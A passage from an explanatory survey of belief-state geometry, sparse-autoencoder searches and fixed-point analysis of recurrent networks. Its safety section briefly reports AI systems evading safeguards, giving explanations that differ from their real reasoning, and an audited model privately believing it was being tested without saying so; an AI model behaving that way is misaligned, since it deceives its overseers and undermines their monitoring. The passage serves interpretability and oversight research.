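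The researchers trained four-layer transformers to predict the next token, then used linear regression to look for the belief about each factor. They recovered all five geometries accurately. Each factor's belief can also be read linearly from a joint representation, so this result doesn't settle how the network stores the beliefs. To investigate that, they counted the directions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. The count was about 100 before training, fell below 10 early in training, and then settled at 11. A joint representation would have needed 135 by the same measure.

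The main networks had a residual stream of only 120 numbers, too few for the full joint representation, so their use of the factored form did not by itself show a preference for it. More importantly, networks with a residual stream of 480 numbers also used the factored form.

To test whether the factors occupied separate directions, the researchers varied the outputs of one factor at a time while holding the other four fixed. Each factor's activations varied mostly in two dimensions, and the overlap between the factors' main directions fell sharply during training. The dimension counts for the five factors added up to 14, but the combined data had only 12 dimensions, so some directions were still shared. The separation was already present in the embeddings, where the 433 token vectors varied mainly in about 12 directions, the number needed to identify all five outputs (two for each Mess3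 process and three for each Bloch Walk).

Part of this result follows from the output layer's use of logarithms. When the factors are independent, a token's probability is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. An accurate forecast therefore needs no more than 12 dimensions in the final layer, where the researchers made their main measurements. In these processes, the belief about each factor also corresponds exactly to the forecast of that factor's next output. The low dimension count shows that the networks did not keep an unnecessary joint representation, but we can't tell from it whether this reflects a general tendency to divide the world into parts or just the demands of next-token prediction.

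### When the factors depend on one another

In a second experiment, the factors formed a chain. Each factor's output selected the settings of the next, so one output might make a Mess3 process stay in its state for a long time, while another might make it leave immediately. The factors were no longer independent but were conditionally independent, because the tokens revealed every output. The network again settled at about 10 dimensions, as the theory predicts.

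The third experiment replaced some tokens with random ones, which broke conditional independence. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so if one component of a token is very surprising, the whole token is more likely to be noise and the observer should give less weight to its other components. Beliefs about different factors then become correlated, and a factored representation loses information that would improve the forecast.

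The researchers added noise by replacing between 0.1 and 50 per cent of tokens. At every noise level, the networks reached a representation of about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5 per cent noise, they stayed close to 10 dimensions. With more noise, they gradually added dimensions as training continued and the loss fell further. Even with half the tokens replaced, the final spread of activations was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

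*Transformers learn factored representations* interprets this as a built-in bias towards factoring and calls the factored solution a "representational attractor". At high noise levels the networks leave that solution, so it isn't an attractor in the usual sense of nonlinear dynamics. Gradient descent could also learn the beliefs about individual factors first without this bias, if they account for most of the achievable improvement and so reduce the loss faster than the correlations between factors do. A useful test would be to train on a source in which the correlations matter more for prediction than the individual factors do.

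Recurrent networks showed a weaker version of the same pattern. A simple recurrent network with 32 hidden units needed about 10 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variation, but one with 64 units needed about 16. LSTMs spread their activations more widely, even at the smaller size. None came close to using the joint representation, not even a recurrent network with 256 units, which was large enough to hold it.

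### Adding up evidence about a hidden cause

The constrained update adds probabilities, which is only an approximation. When the hidden state doesn't change, addition is exact for log-odds. The log-odds of a statement with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and each independent piece of evidence changes them by a fixed amount. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, investigated whether transformers use this fact.

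The sequences consisted of groups of three tokens with a separator after each group. One token in the group, the parent, was plus or minus with equal probability. The other two, the children, each matched the parent's value with probability p. The three tokens appeared in random order, so the parent was a hidden cause until its own token appeared. Each of the three contexts had its own six symbols and its own value of p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

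With p = 0.8, one child with the value plus raises the log-odds that the parent is plus to 1.39, or a probability of 80 per cent. A second plus doubles the log-odds to 2.77, or 94 per cent. If the children disagree, the log-odds return to zero. An optimal predictor therefore must store which of the three variables have already appeared and the log-odds of the parent's value. Together, these determine the causal state of the process within each group.

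Mohammadpour and Franke also tested whether the network could predict the parent after both children had appeared in a context where it was never trained to do so. This analysis of an ideal learner doesn't cover that case, because the causal states specify the correct answer but don't determine what a trained network will do. A network could perfectly predict everything in its training objective and still give any answer here. Success would have to come from the way the network is built, for instance if it represented tokens with the same role in similar ways and applied one shared calculation to all three contexts.

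The researchers trained 45 networks, each with two layers and 4,051 weights, varying the untested context and the random starting point. The networks generalised, though imperfectly. Their error in the untested cases was about ten times their average error, but still far lower than a random baseline's. They were good at recognising that the parent had to come next, but less accurate about the probability of its value.

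The calculation has two stages. In every network, only one of the two attention layers contributed usefully, and its weights depended on the tokens' positions rather than their identities. This layer came closer to averaging the tokens than to adding them, because attention weights add up to 1. The average of two matching children points in the same direction as a single child, so one coordinate of the result shows whether the evidence favours plus, favours minus or is balanced, but not how much evidence there is.

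The final layer normalisation restores the missing count by rescaling each vector to a standard size. The vector also contains components that identify which variables have appeared. These partly cancel when two different tokens are averaged, so the vector is shorter after two children than after one. Rescaling it to the standard size then enlarges everything in it, including the evidence about the parent. In the context with the untested cases, the vector shrank only 67 per cent as much as in the other contexts, so the networks underestimated the strength of two matching pieces of evidence.

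Mohammadpour and Franke then changed the evidence coordinate directly, which the Mess3 studies had not done. If the coordinate works as a belief about the parent, changing it after one child should change the forecasts for both the parent and the other child in the proportions Bayes' rule requires. With p = 0.8, for example, raising the parent's probability of plus from 50 to 80 per cent should raise the other child's from 50 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. The forecasts changed together in roughly these proportions, most closely when p was 0.9. The network's predictions therefore depend on the coordinate, which a probe alone could not have shown.

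However, the parent is hidden only temporarily, and in most cases the loss directly trains the network to predict its token. A topic or an author's intention may never appear as a token, and Mohammadpour and Franke leave such causes to future work. The networks also cannot have learned that the parent causes the children, because a chain in which one child determines the parent and the parent determines the other child could produce exactly the same sequences.

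## Can belief states be found in language models trained on real text?

In the experiments on small transformers, researchers chose the hidden states of the process that generated the training data, so they knew the correct belief after every token. With ordinary text, they don't know the hidden states or the correct beliefs.

Reconstructing the states from the text itself appears infeasible, because the length of strings whose probabilities can be estimated reliably grows only with the logarithm of the data set's size. If text had an entropy rate of 3 bits per token, ten trillion tokens would be enough for strings of only about 14 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. Much of what a reader must remember, such as who is speaking or what a document is about, depends on words much further back. In online discussions, some supporters of computational mechanics also suspect that exact reconstruction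 would take too much computation for realistic data, although they cite no proof.

Researchers have instead planted a known variable in text, searched language models for shapes that look like sets of beliefs, and studied prompts for which the right belief is easy to work out.

### A planted variable

In the closest successor to the small-transformer experiments, Jerpelea trained a new transformer on text from a language model that had been pushed in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. Each direction typically lasted about 20 tokens. An ideal observer who knew the switching rule and the writing model's exact probabilities would identify the active direction correctly 76 per cent of the time. A linear probe on the new transformer was correct 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. A probe on a control transformer, whose training text had no ring,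 was correct 52 per cent of the time.

Knowing the ring helps only after the first switch, because before then there is no previous direction to narrow down the current one. The two transformers scored almost the same on tokens before the first switch, so the first transformer's advantage seems to come from having learned which directions can follow one another.

Jerpelea also examined how the transformer arranged the eight directions, by averaging its activations over all the tokens written under each one. The averages formed a ring in the correct order. But the ring could have come from memory of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour of the current one and might leave traces for a few tokens. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, the ring no longer appeared in the two main dimensions of variation, but it did appear in another plane, which accounted for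 38 per cent of the variation among the averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight points round a circle, the correct one fitted best. In the control transformers, the correct order did not fit unusually well.

The eight directions had been chosen to be unrelated in meaning, so their arrangement reflects only the order in which they tended to occur. Neighbouring directions lead to more similar futures than distant ones, so a network that represents similar forecasts in similar ways will place them close together. However, Jerpelea did not intervene on the ring to test whether the transformer uses it. The experiment shows only that a transformer can pick up a hidden Markov variable added to text, and the variables that matter in ordinary English may not behave like one.

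### Searching Gemma for simplexes

Beliefs about three hidden states fill a triangle, and those about four fill a tetrahedron. Such a shape is called a simplex and has one corner for each hidden state. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for simplexes in Gemma-2-9B, an openly available Google model with 9 billion weights, without deciding beforehand what the corners should mean. Simplex, the research organisation, supported the work with a scholarship and computing resources.

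Levinson began the search with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. This was an existing autoencoder for Gemma's layer 20, with 16,384 latents, about 68 of which were active for an average token. Levinson then used a clustering algorithm to sort the latents into 512 groups, and in a separate run into 768, so that the directions in each group lay close to a shared low-dimensional space.

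For each promising group, Levinson ran web text through Gemma and kept only that group's contribution to the vector at each token. Another network was fitted to approximate each contribution as a weighted average of K corner points. The weights, called barycentric coordinates, were never negative and added up to 1, so they have the same form as a belief. Levinson repeated the fit with K from 2 to 7 and looked for the value beyond which adding corners improved the fit only slightly.

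Thirteen groups passed this geometric screening, eleven with three corners and two with four. For comparison, Levinson also grouped latents at random, and three of these groups passed. The difference is weak evidence of belief states, because the clustering algorithm, unlike random grouping, is designed to select latents that share a low-dimensional space.

Levinson had first tried the procedure on a small transformer trained on five processes at once (three versions of Mess3 and two Bloch Walks). The procedure found a separate group of latents for each process, but these groups predicted the correct beliefs with an average R² of only 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. Since the method recovered these known beliefs only partially, it could easily miss some in Gemma.

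### The tiling artefact

A simplex can appear even if the model has no beliefs of the relevant kind. Suppose one latent is active in legal text, another in computer code and a third in conversation. Their contributions would have three extreme points and might fit a triangle well, even if the model never represents a passage as, say, 60 per cent likely to be legal and 40 per cent code. The latents would merely cover different regions. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact.

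Levinson tested for this on the 50 tokens whose predicted probabilities varied the most. For each token, one linear model predicted its log probability from the barycentric coordinates, while others each used a single latent. Levinson argues that if the latents are only tiles, the best single latent should predict as well as the coordinates do. Levinson ran the test separately on samples near the corners of the simplex and samples in its interior, where a belief would be uncertain.

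Five of the 13 real groups passed on at least one set of samples, and none of the null groups did. The table shows the percentage of the 50 tokens for which the coordinates beat the best latent, and the results of a second test, in which Levinson tried to change Gemma's output.

| Group | Latents | Wins near corners | Wins in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | Did not qualify |
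| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | Did not qualify |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | Did not qualify |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | Did not qualify |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Null 512_138 | 51 | 0% | 0% | 0.358 |
| Null 512_345 | 47 | 6% | 0% | 0.150 |
| Null 768_310 | 17 | 22% | 0% | 0.272 |

The paper almost certainly has a mistake in a table caption, which states that one null group passes in the interior. In the table's rows, no null group won there for even one token, and the abstract and main text also contradict the caption.

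A bigger problem is that the test does not rule out tiling. Suppose the three contexts in the example are equally common, and the logarithm of a token's probability is −2 in legal text, −5 in code and −8 in conversation. The legal latent separates legal text from the other two contexts but does not distinguish code from conversation, so it explains 75 per cent of the variation. The conversation latent also explains 75 per cent, and the code latent explains none. The barycentric coordinates identify all three contexts, so they explain 100 per cent and outperform any single latent, even though every passage belongs entirely to one context. With three corners, the coordinates contain two independent numbers, so a fairer test would compare them with the best pair of latents.

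The null groups are also a poor comparison. Two of them are about twice as large as the largest real group, so they have more latents that might include a strong single predictor, which makes the test harder to pass. Three null groups are also too few. If five of the 16 groups passed and passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real, all three null groups would still fail 29 per cent of the time. Levinson also reports very small p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, by treating the 50 tokens as independent, but the tokens' probabilities come from the same positions in the same texts and are likely to rise and fall together.

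### Trying to steer Gemma

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. Levinson steered Gemma from one corner of a simplex towards another, then had a second language model judge whether the resulting text matched the description of the target corner. A group qualified for this test only if the judge could recognise ordinary text from at least two of its corners. Four of the five groups that had passed the prediction test did not qualify, so only one group could pass both tests.

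That group, 768_596, had the highest steering score, at 0.419. But each score is the best from nine combinations of strength and duration, and one null group scored 0.358, higher than seven of the eight real groups that qualified. So steering does not separate real groups from null ones in general.

The corners of 768_596 seem to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. Levinson calls the second-person corner a "phantom" because the judge could rarely recognise text from it, even though most of the samples that were near a corner were near this one. Steering worked between the other two corners, which form a line. Levinson had excluded simplexes with two corners from the search because they are no different from ordinary linear features, so the best-supported part of this result may be just a linear feature.

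The coordinates of 768_596 also lost their predictive advantage in the interior, where a model would represent uncertainty. Those of 512_181 had this advantage everywhere, which makes it the stronger candidate by this measure, but its corners have no clear meaning. Levinson suggests that its 26 latents may combine several overlapping distinctions instead of representing a single belief.

Sparse autoencoders may make belief states harder to find. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of trained networks, describes a curve in a language model along which words are arranged by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". The autoencoder split this curve into 23 latents with labels such as words beginning with "Hor" or references to statistical correlation, and none of the labels mentioned rhyme. In Levinson's small transformer, separate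 latents similarly covered different parts of a belief geometry known to be present, so finding latents that each cover only part of a geometry is not evidence against belief states.

A more demanding test would check whether the coordinates change from token to token according to an update rule, as true belief states do. Features that happen to form a triangle would not be expected to follow such a rule. Levinson's tests examine each position separately, so they don't check this.

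### Steering along a curve of beliefs

With a carefully chosen prompt, researchers can know the correct belief even for a model trained on real text. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the mean suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the predicted mean soon followed, but the predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again.

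Sarfati and colleagues found that as the mean varied from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the model's activations traced a curve. They then tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to one of 500. Moving its activations in a straight line towards those for 700 shifted the mean but also made the predictions far too spread out. Following the curve changed the mean but kept the spread close to 100. Goodfire reports a similar result for a small network that predicts images of a car in a valley. Steering along a curve moved the car smoothly, while steering in straight lines garbled the images or made the car jump.

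Sarfati and colleagues conclude that purely linear descriptions of concepts are often inadequate. This does not necessarily conflict with the linear belief geometry in small transformers. Beliefs about the mean can be represented as points in a very large simplex, where each corner represents certainty about one value. A path that visits the corners between 300 and 700 in turn has to bend. The straight line from 300 to 700 passes through beliefs that divide the probability between those two values. At its midpoint, the forecast would have a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of about 224. The excess spread under straight-line steering is at least in the direction this explanation predicts.

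In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied stories instead of numbers. After each sentence, they asked a language model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. Linear probes could predict the ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without any question. Emotions that were close together in the ratings were also close together in the activations (r = 0.92), and the same was true of genres (r = 0.89). Steering towards an emotion moved the ratings in the expected direction.

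This is good evidence that the model tracks a story's mood in an organised way, and that its answers depend on this representation. It is less clear that the ratings are beliefs in the sense used in computational mechanics. Bigelow and colleagues average each rating over the probabilities of all eleven possible answers. A model that puts all its probability on 5 therefore gets the same score as one that splits it evenly between 0 and 10, although a belief state would distinguish the two. The process that generates the text is also unknown, so it can't be used to check whether the model updates its ratings correctly.

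### When beliefs do not determine actions

Language models increasingly work as agents that choose actions as well as predict text. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's choices follow from the information inside it. The agent, the openly available model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a small grid. Probes estimated its beliefs about its position, the key and the door. A separate model inferred from its choices how much it valued each possible next state.

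The belief-action gap is the value that the agent gives up by not taking the best action for its own estimated belief:

R = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, chosen action)].

Here V(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and E is the average over the states in the belief. Suppose an agent believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the key is to its right and a 20 per cent chance that it is to its left. Moving towards the key is worth 1 and moving away is worth 0. The expected value is 0.8 for going right and 0.2 for going left, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.6. It loses a further 0.2 compared with an agent that knows where the key is, because of its uncertainty rather than a poor choice.

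Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues forced the agent to act at once and 0.268 when they let it write out its reasoning first. With reasoning, its choices were more consistent with the decoded beliefs, but those beliefs were less accurate. The position probe was exactly right 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards.

These figures depend heavily on the estimates behind them. Before reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of the agent's actions, and random guessing among four actions would give 25 per cent, so part of the larger gap may come from a poor model of the agent's goals. The whole grid was also visible in the prompt, so an ideal observer would have had no uncertainty. The uncertainty in the decoded beliefs therefore reflects the agent's representation or the probe.

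Interventions provide more direct evidence. Adding a sentence to the agent's written reasoning that endorsed its second choice usually changed its decision, and did so in 62.5 per cent of cases where it had been at least 95 per cent sure. Editing its activations had much less effect. A probe could detect how settled the agent was on a decision from the last few tokens of reasoning, but pushing the activations at those tokens towards a particular action succeeded only 3.6 per cent of the time, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Okcu and colleagues caution that other edits might work better, and knowing how settled a decision is does not reveal which action it favours. Even so, if a monitor finds the right belief inside an agent, the agent may still not act on it. In three cases, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

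### The case for safety research and the objections

Simplex presents its work as a contribution to AI safety. In an interview in *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025), Shai describes AI systems as "grown" rather than engineered, because developers set up the training process without designing what it produces. Riechers adds that some systems evade safeguards or give explanations that do not match their real reasoning. If behaviour can mislead, researchers need to inspect the internal activity and have some idea of what to look for.

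Computational mechanics could help researchers decide what to look for in a language model. Simplex argues that the statistics of the training data determine the beliefs that a good predictor needs, so researchers can derive the geometry of those beliefs before examining the network and then test whether it is there. The same reasoning could apply to the characters that a language model adopts. Its training text comes from many kinds of author, so a prompt gives the model evidence about which kind is writing. In principle, a monitor could track the model's belief about the kind of author and detect a shift towards an undesirable character.

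Predicting the geometry in advance has worked for small artificial sources, but it requires a known source. Levinson could only search Gemma for whatever simplices were there, without deriving a particular one from its training data. Jerpelea proposes a better test, in which researchers choose a variable such as syntax, estimate from a training corpus how it changes over time, and use this estimate to predict its geometry in a model whose training data are public. Success would show that researchers can use the theory to learn something new about a real language model.

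Scaling up may also require new theory. Participants in online discussions point out that computational mechanics has been developed mainly for hidden Markov models and lacks convenient tools for nested structures such as clauses within clauses. A hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can represent these structures, but this helps little in practice without a compact way to describe the states. Some participants see more promise in a version of the epsilon-machine with inputs as well as outputs, which is still underdeveloped. This version would suit agents better than a theory of passive prediction, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

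One reader asked Simplex whether studying belief geometry might contribute more to AI capabilities than to safety. The concern is reasonable, because a theory of what a network must remember to predict well could also help someone design a better predictor. Goodfire openly hopes that its work on neural geometry will help improve models as well as understand and control them. The results are still too far from practical language models to have had much effect on either capabilities or safety, and which benefits more may depend on which application comes first.

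Meanwhile, some of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards work with quicker results. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their text alone.

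One of the more practical tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method needs no theory of where the activations came from. Its training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked them with other methods.

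In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are already understandable, even in very large models. He also suggests that researchers can study them without first untangling the network with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

Computational mechanics never depended on explaining every component, so Anthropic's change of direction does not count directly against it. A belief state describes what information a network holds about the future, whatever mechanism stores it, and Lindsey's new priorities include studying models at different levels of abstraction. The timetable is a harder condition to meet. Anthropic's tools for reading activations have already helped audit deployed models, but researchers have not yet confidently identified a belief simplex in a model trained on real text.

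## What do fixed points and attractors reveal about trained recurrent networks?

A belief state specifies what a predictor needs to remember, but not how a network retains it from one step to the next. Attractors can retain this information in a recurrent network, as they did in the single unit that stored a bit. Researchers can look for them in a trained network's update rule without knowing the hidden states of the process that produced its data.

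### Memories as attractors

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) showed how a network could store a set of memories as attractors. Each neuron in the network is either on or off, and a memory is a pattern of on and off neurons. The connection Tᵢⱼ between neurons i and j is the number of memories in which they agree minus the number in which they differ. Neurons update one at a time in random order. Neuron i switches on if Σⱼ TᵢⱼVⱼ is positive and off if it is negative, where Vⱼ is 1 if neuron j is on and 0 if it is off.

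Because the connections are symmetric, no update can raise the quantity

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ.

The network has finitely many patterns, so it eventually reaches one that no single update would change. If it starts from a damaged copy of a memory, it usually ends at the intact version. A network with 30 neurons and five memories reached the nearest memory more than 90 per cent of the time when at most five neurons were wrong.

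Memories interfere with one another because they share connections. With 100 neurons and ten memories, the correct memory pushes each neuron in the right direction with a strength of about 50. The other nine add a random push with a standard deviation of about 21, which outweighs the correct one about 0.9 per cent of the time. The estimated chance that all 100 neurons stay correct is therefore about 40 per cent, though it was 60 per cent in Hopfield's simulations. He found that a network of N neurons could hold about 0.15N memories before errors became severe.

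Hopfield's rule places these attractors in advance, but others appear alongside them. When he started the 30-neuron network from random patterns, about 10 per cent of runs ended in stable patterns with no obvious meaning. He also tried networks with random connections, which stored nothing. Each led from 50 different starts to only two or three end states. Finding an attractor therefore does not show that a network has learned anything.

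### How to find fixed points

Researchers have to search for a trained network's attractors because gradient descent does not place them at chosen locations. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) introduced the standard method. For a network that updates its state h to F(h, x) when the input is x, the method works as follows.

1. Run the trained network on its task and record many of its states.
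2. Hold the input constant, usually at zero. Starting from each recorded state, adjust h to reduce q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖², which is half the squared distance between a state and its successor. The weights stay the same throughout.
3. Keep the points where q is zero to within numerical precision, which are fixed points, and those where q is merely very small, which are slow points.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each point and find its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of size above 1 means that small displacements in that direction grow, and a complex eigenvalue means that they rotate.
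5. Start the network just beside each unstable point and see where it goes.

Sussillo and Barak's own networks run in continuous time, so their q uses the rate of change of the network's state, and a direction is stable if its eigenvalue has a negative real part. The reasoning is otherwise the same.

Running a network finds its attractors but misses its unstable fixed points. For example, running the one-unit network with w = 1.5 from a start at 0.3 takes the state to the attractor at 0.859, while reducing q from the same start takes it to the unstable fixed point at 0. In larger networks, the most useful unstable points are often saddles, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along a few.

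### What the linear approximation guarantees

Close to a fixed point, a small displacement δ changes approximately according to δₜ₊₁ = Jδₜ, where J is the Jacobian. This linear rule is much easier to analyse than the full network. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, justify the approximation with the Hartman–Grobman theorem. The theorem guarantees that the true dynamics have the same qualitative form as the linear ones in some region around the point, provided that the point is hyperbolic (no eigenvalue of J has magnitude 1).

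The one-unit network with w = 1 is not hyperbolic at zero. The linear rule predicts that a state of 0.5 will stay at 0.5, but the real state slowly decays to about 0.04 after 1,000 steps. This gap in the theorem is awkward because a network that stores a continuous quantity needs directions with eigenvalues close to 1, in which its state neither grows nor decays. Smith and colleagues note that the gap has not caused major problems in practice.

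Inputs also complicate the analysis, because a constant input changes the update rule and so moves the fixed points, while a strong pulse can carry the state far from all of them. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. They had to search for fixed points separately under each input, and found one in the middle of every oscillation. The linear rule predicted the right frequencies even though the trajectories stayed far from these points, outside any region that the theorem was known to cover. When the researchers checked why, they found that the linear term in the network's equations was at least twice as large as the quadratic term for all 51 waves.

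*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) argues that linearisation is not valid around slow points, that researchers choose the cut-off for "slow" subjectively, and that no linear approximation can cover a region with several separate fixed points. It proposes fitting one low-dimensional nonlinear model to the network's activity instead.

The objection to cut-offs is fair. Sussillo and Barak accepted slow points with q up to 10⁻⁴ in one network, while *JEDI* (2026), which infers dynamics from neural activity, uses a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a trained network and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from the motor cortex. The objection to slow points is weaker. Sussillo and Barak add the remaining drift to the linear rule as a constant, and require the linear term to outweigh both this drift and the quadratic term. These conditions can justify using the linear rule as an approximation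 over a short time, but not drawing conclusions about where the state eventually settles.

### A three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak's clearest example is a network with three input channels and three outputs. Each channel occasionally delivers a pulse of +1 or −1. Each output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its channel and ignore the other two channels, so the network must remember one of eight combinations of signs.

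They trained a network of 1,000 units, searched for fixed points from 600 of its states, and found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each combination, arranged like the corners of a cube. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. A state that starts close to one of these saddles moves to one attractor or another, depending on which side it starts. The remaining two points had four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

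To test whether the network used the saddles to switch, the researchers varied the size of one pulse from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until it crossed to the other side and moved to the new attractor. This experiment changes the input and observes the effect, so it is stronger evidence than the map of fixed points alone.

The eight attractors and the saddles between them arose through training, without anyone designing them. Some pairs of attractors had more than one saddle between them, a redundancy that does not appear in networks designed to store eight patterns.

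### Slow points and ghosts

Another of Sussillo and Barak's networks, with 100 units, was trained to output the average of the last two input pulses. The pulses could take any value within a range, so the network had to store two continuous quantities. A plane of fixed points would store them perfectly, but the trained network had a curved sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points. The state drifted along this sheet over about 1,000 seconds, but a trial lasted only about 30, so the drift hardly mattered. Random changes to the weights made the sheet less accurate, yet mean squared error remained below 0.01.

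A slow point can also be a ghost, the remnant of an attractor that has disappeared. When an input of 0.3 pushed the one-unit network out of its negative state, the state crossed zero at the ninth step. An input of 0.21 is barely enough to remove the negative attractor, and the crossing then takes roughly 80 steps because the state changes very slowly near −0.58, where the attractor disappeared. A search for small values of q still finds this point, even though no fixed point remains there.

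Ghosts could help a brain or network measure time, because a small change in input greatly alters how long the state lingers near them. Durstewitz and colleagues describe recordings from the anterior cingulate cortex of rats, in which neural activity slows markedly as the animals reach a decision point. A chain of ghosts would produce this pattern, but a change in the input to that region could also slow its activity. Durstewitz and colleagues consider continuous sets of attractors well supported, citing the ability of fish and mammals to hold their eyes at arbitrary positions.

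### Adding up sentiment along a line

These tasks were artificial, but the method has also explained much of what recurrent networks do with real text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, update-gate networks (a simpler gated design) and standard recurrent networks on each dataset.

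Their main example was an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Its individual units seemed hard to interpret, but two or three dimensions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in its states. The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points, with q below 10⁻⁸, along a curve whose ends corresponded to positive and negative classifications. With no input, the state quickly stopped moving wherever it was along the curve. Such a continuous row of fixed points is called a line attractor.

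To find out how words moved the state, they linearised the network around each fixed point. If x is the input vector for a word, its effect k steps later is

Σₐ λₐᵏ **r**ₐ (**ℓ**ₐ · J_inp x).

J_inp converts a small change in the input into a change in the state. For each eigenvalue λₐ, the left eigenvector **ℓ**ₐ determines how much of the word's effect enters the corresponding mode, and the right eigenvector **r**ₐ gives the direction in which the state then moves.

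A mode with eigenvalue λ fades over about 1/|ln|λ|| tokens. The slowest mode lasted about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, while the average Yelp review has 175 words. A word at the start of an average review would keep about 84 per cent of its effect in the slowest mode but only 17 per cent in the next two. Positive and negative words pushed the slowest mode in opposite directions, neutral words hardly moved it, and its right eigenvector pointed along the line. The network kept a running tally of sentiment. An ideal observer would add up log-odds in the same way if every word were independent evidence.

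The other architectures and datasets gave nearly the same result. One exception was a standard recurrent network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. If the networks mainly count positive and negative words, as this explanation holds, their accuracy should be little better than that of a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order.

| Dataset | Bag of words | Standard recurrent | Update-gate | GRU | LSTM |
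|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

On IMDB, every recurrent network did slightly worse than the bag-of-words model. On Yelp, the gated networks did about two points better than it, and a line attractor that only adds up separate words cannot explain the difference. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that the networks have an additional mechanism for phrases such as "not bad".

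The linear description also does not reproduce the network. Its error was about 10 per cent over a single step, but the errors accumulated over a document, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so a linear model is good enough for most of the task, and the poor result came from approximating this particular network.

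*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applied the same method to networks that sort users' requests into seven categories. It found saddles as well as stable points.

### Do different networks find the same solution?

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019), from the same research group, examined how far the solution depends on the network. The group trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size, weight penalty and random starting point. The tasks were the three-bit memory, generating sine waves, and context-dependent integration, in which a cue indicates which of two noisy inputs the network should add up.

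They first compared geometry by measuring how well a linear transformation could align two networks' responses to the same inputs. Networks with the same architecture or activation function tended to have similar geometry. In one comparison, trained networks had more similar geometry to untrained networks with the same activation function than to trained networks with a different one. High similarity on this measure is therefore poor evidence that two networks have learned the same computation.

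The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. For the memory task, the researchers built a graph of each network by starting it 100 times beside each fixed point and recording which fixed points it reached. The graphs were very similar across architectures, typically with eight stable points and saddles between them. All the architectures also integrated evidence along approximate lines of fixed points, although gated networks used more slow directions to do so.

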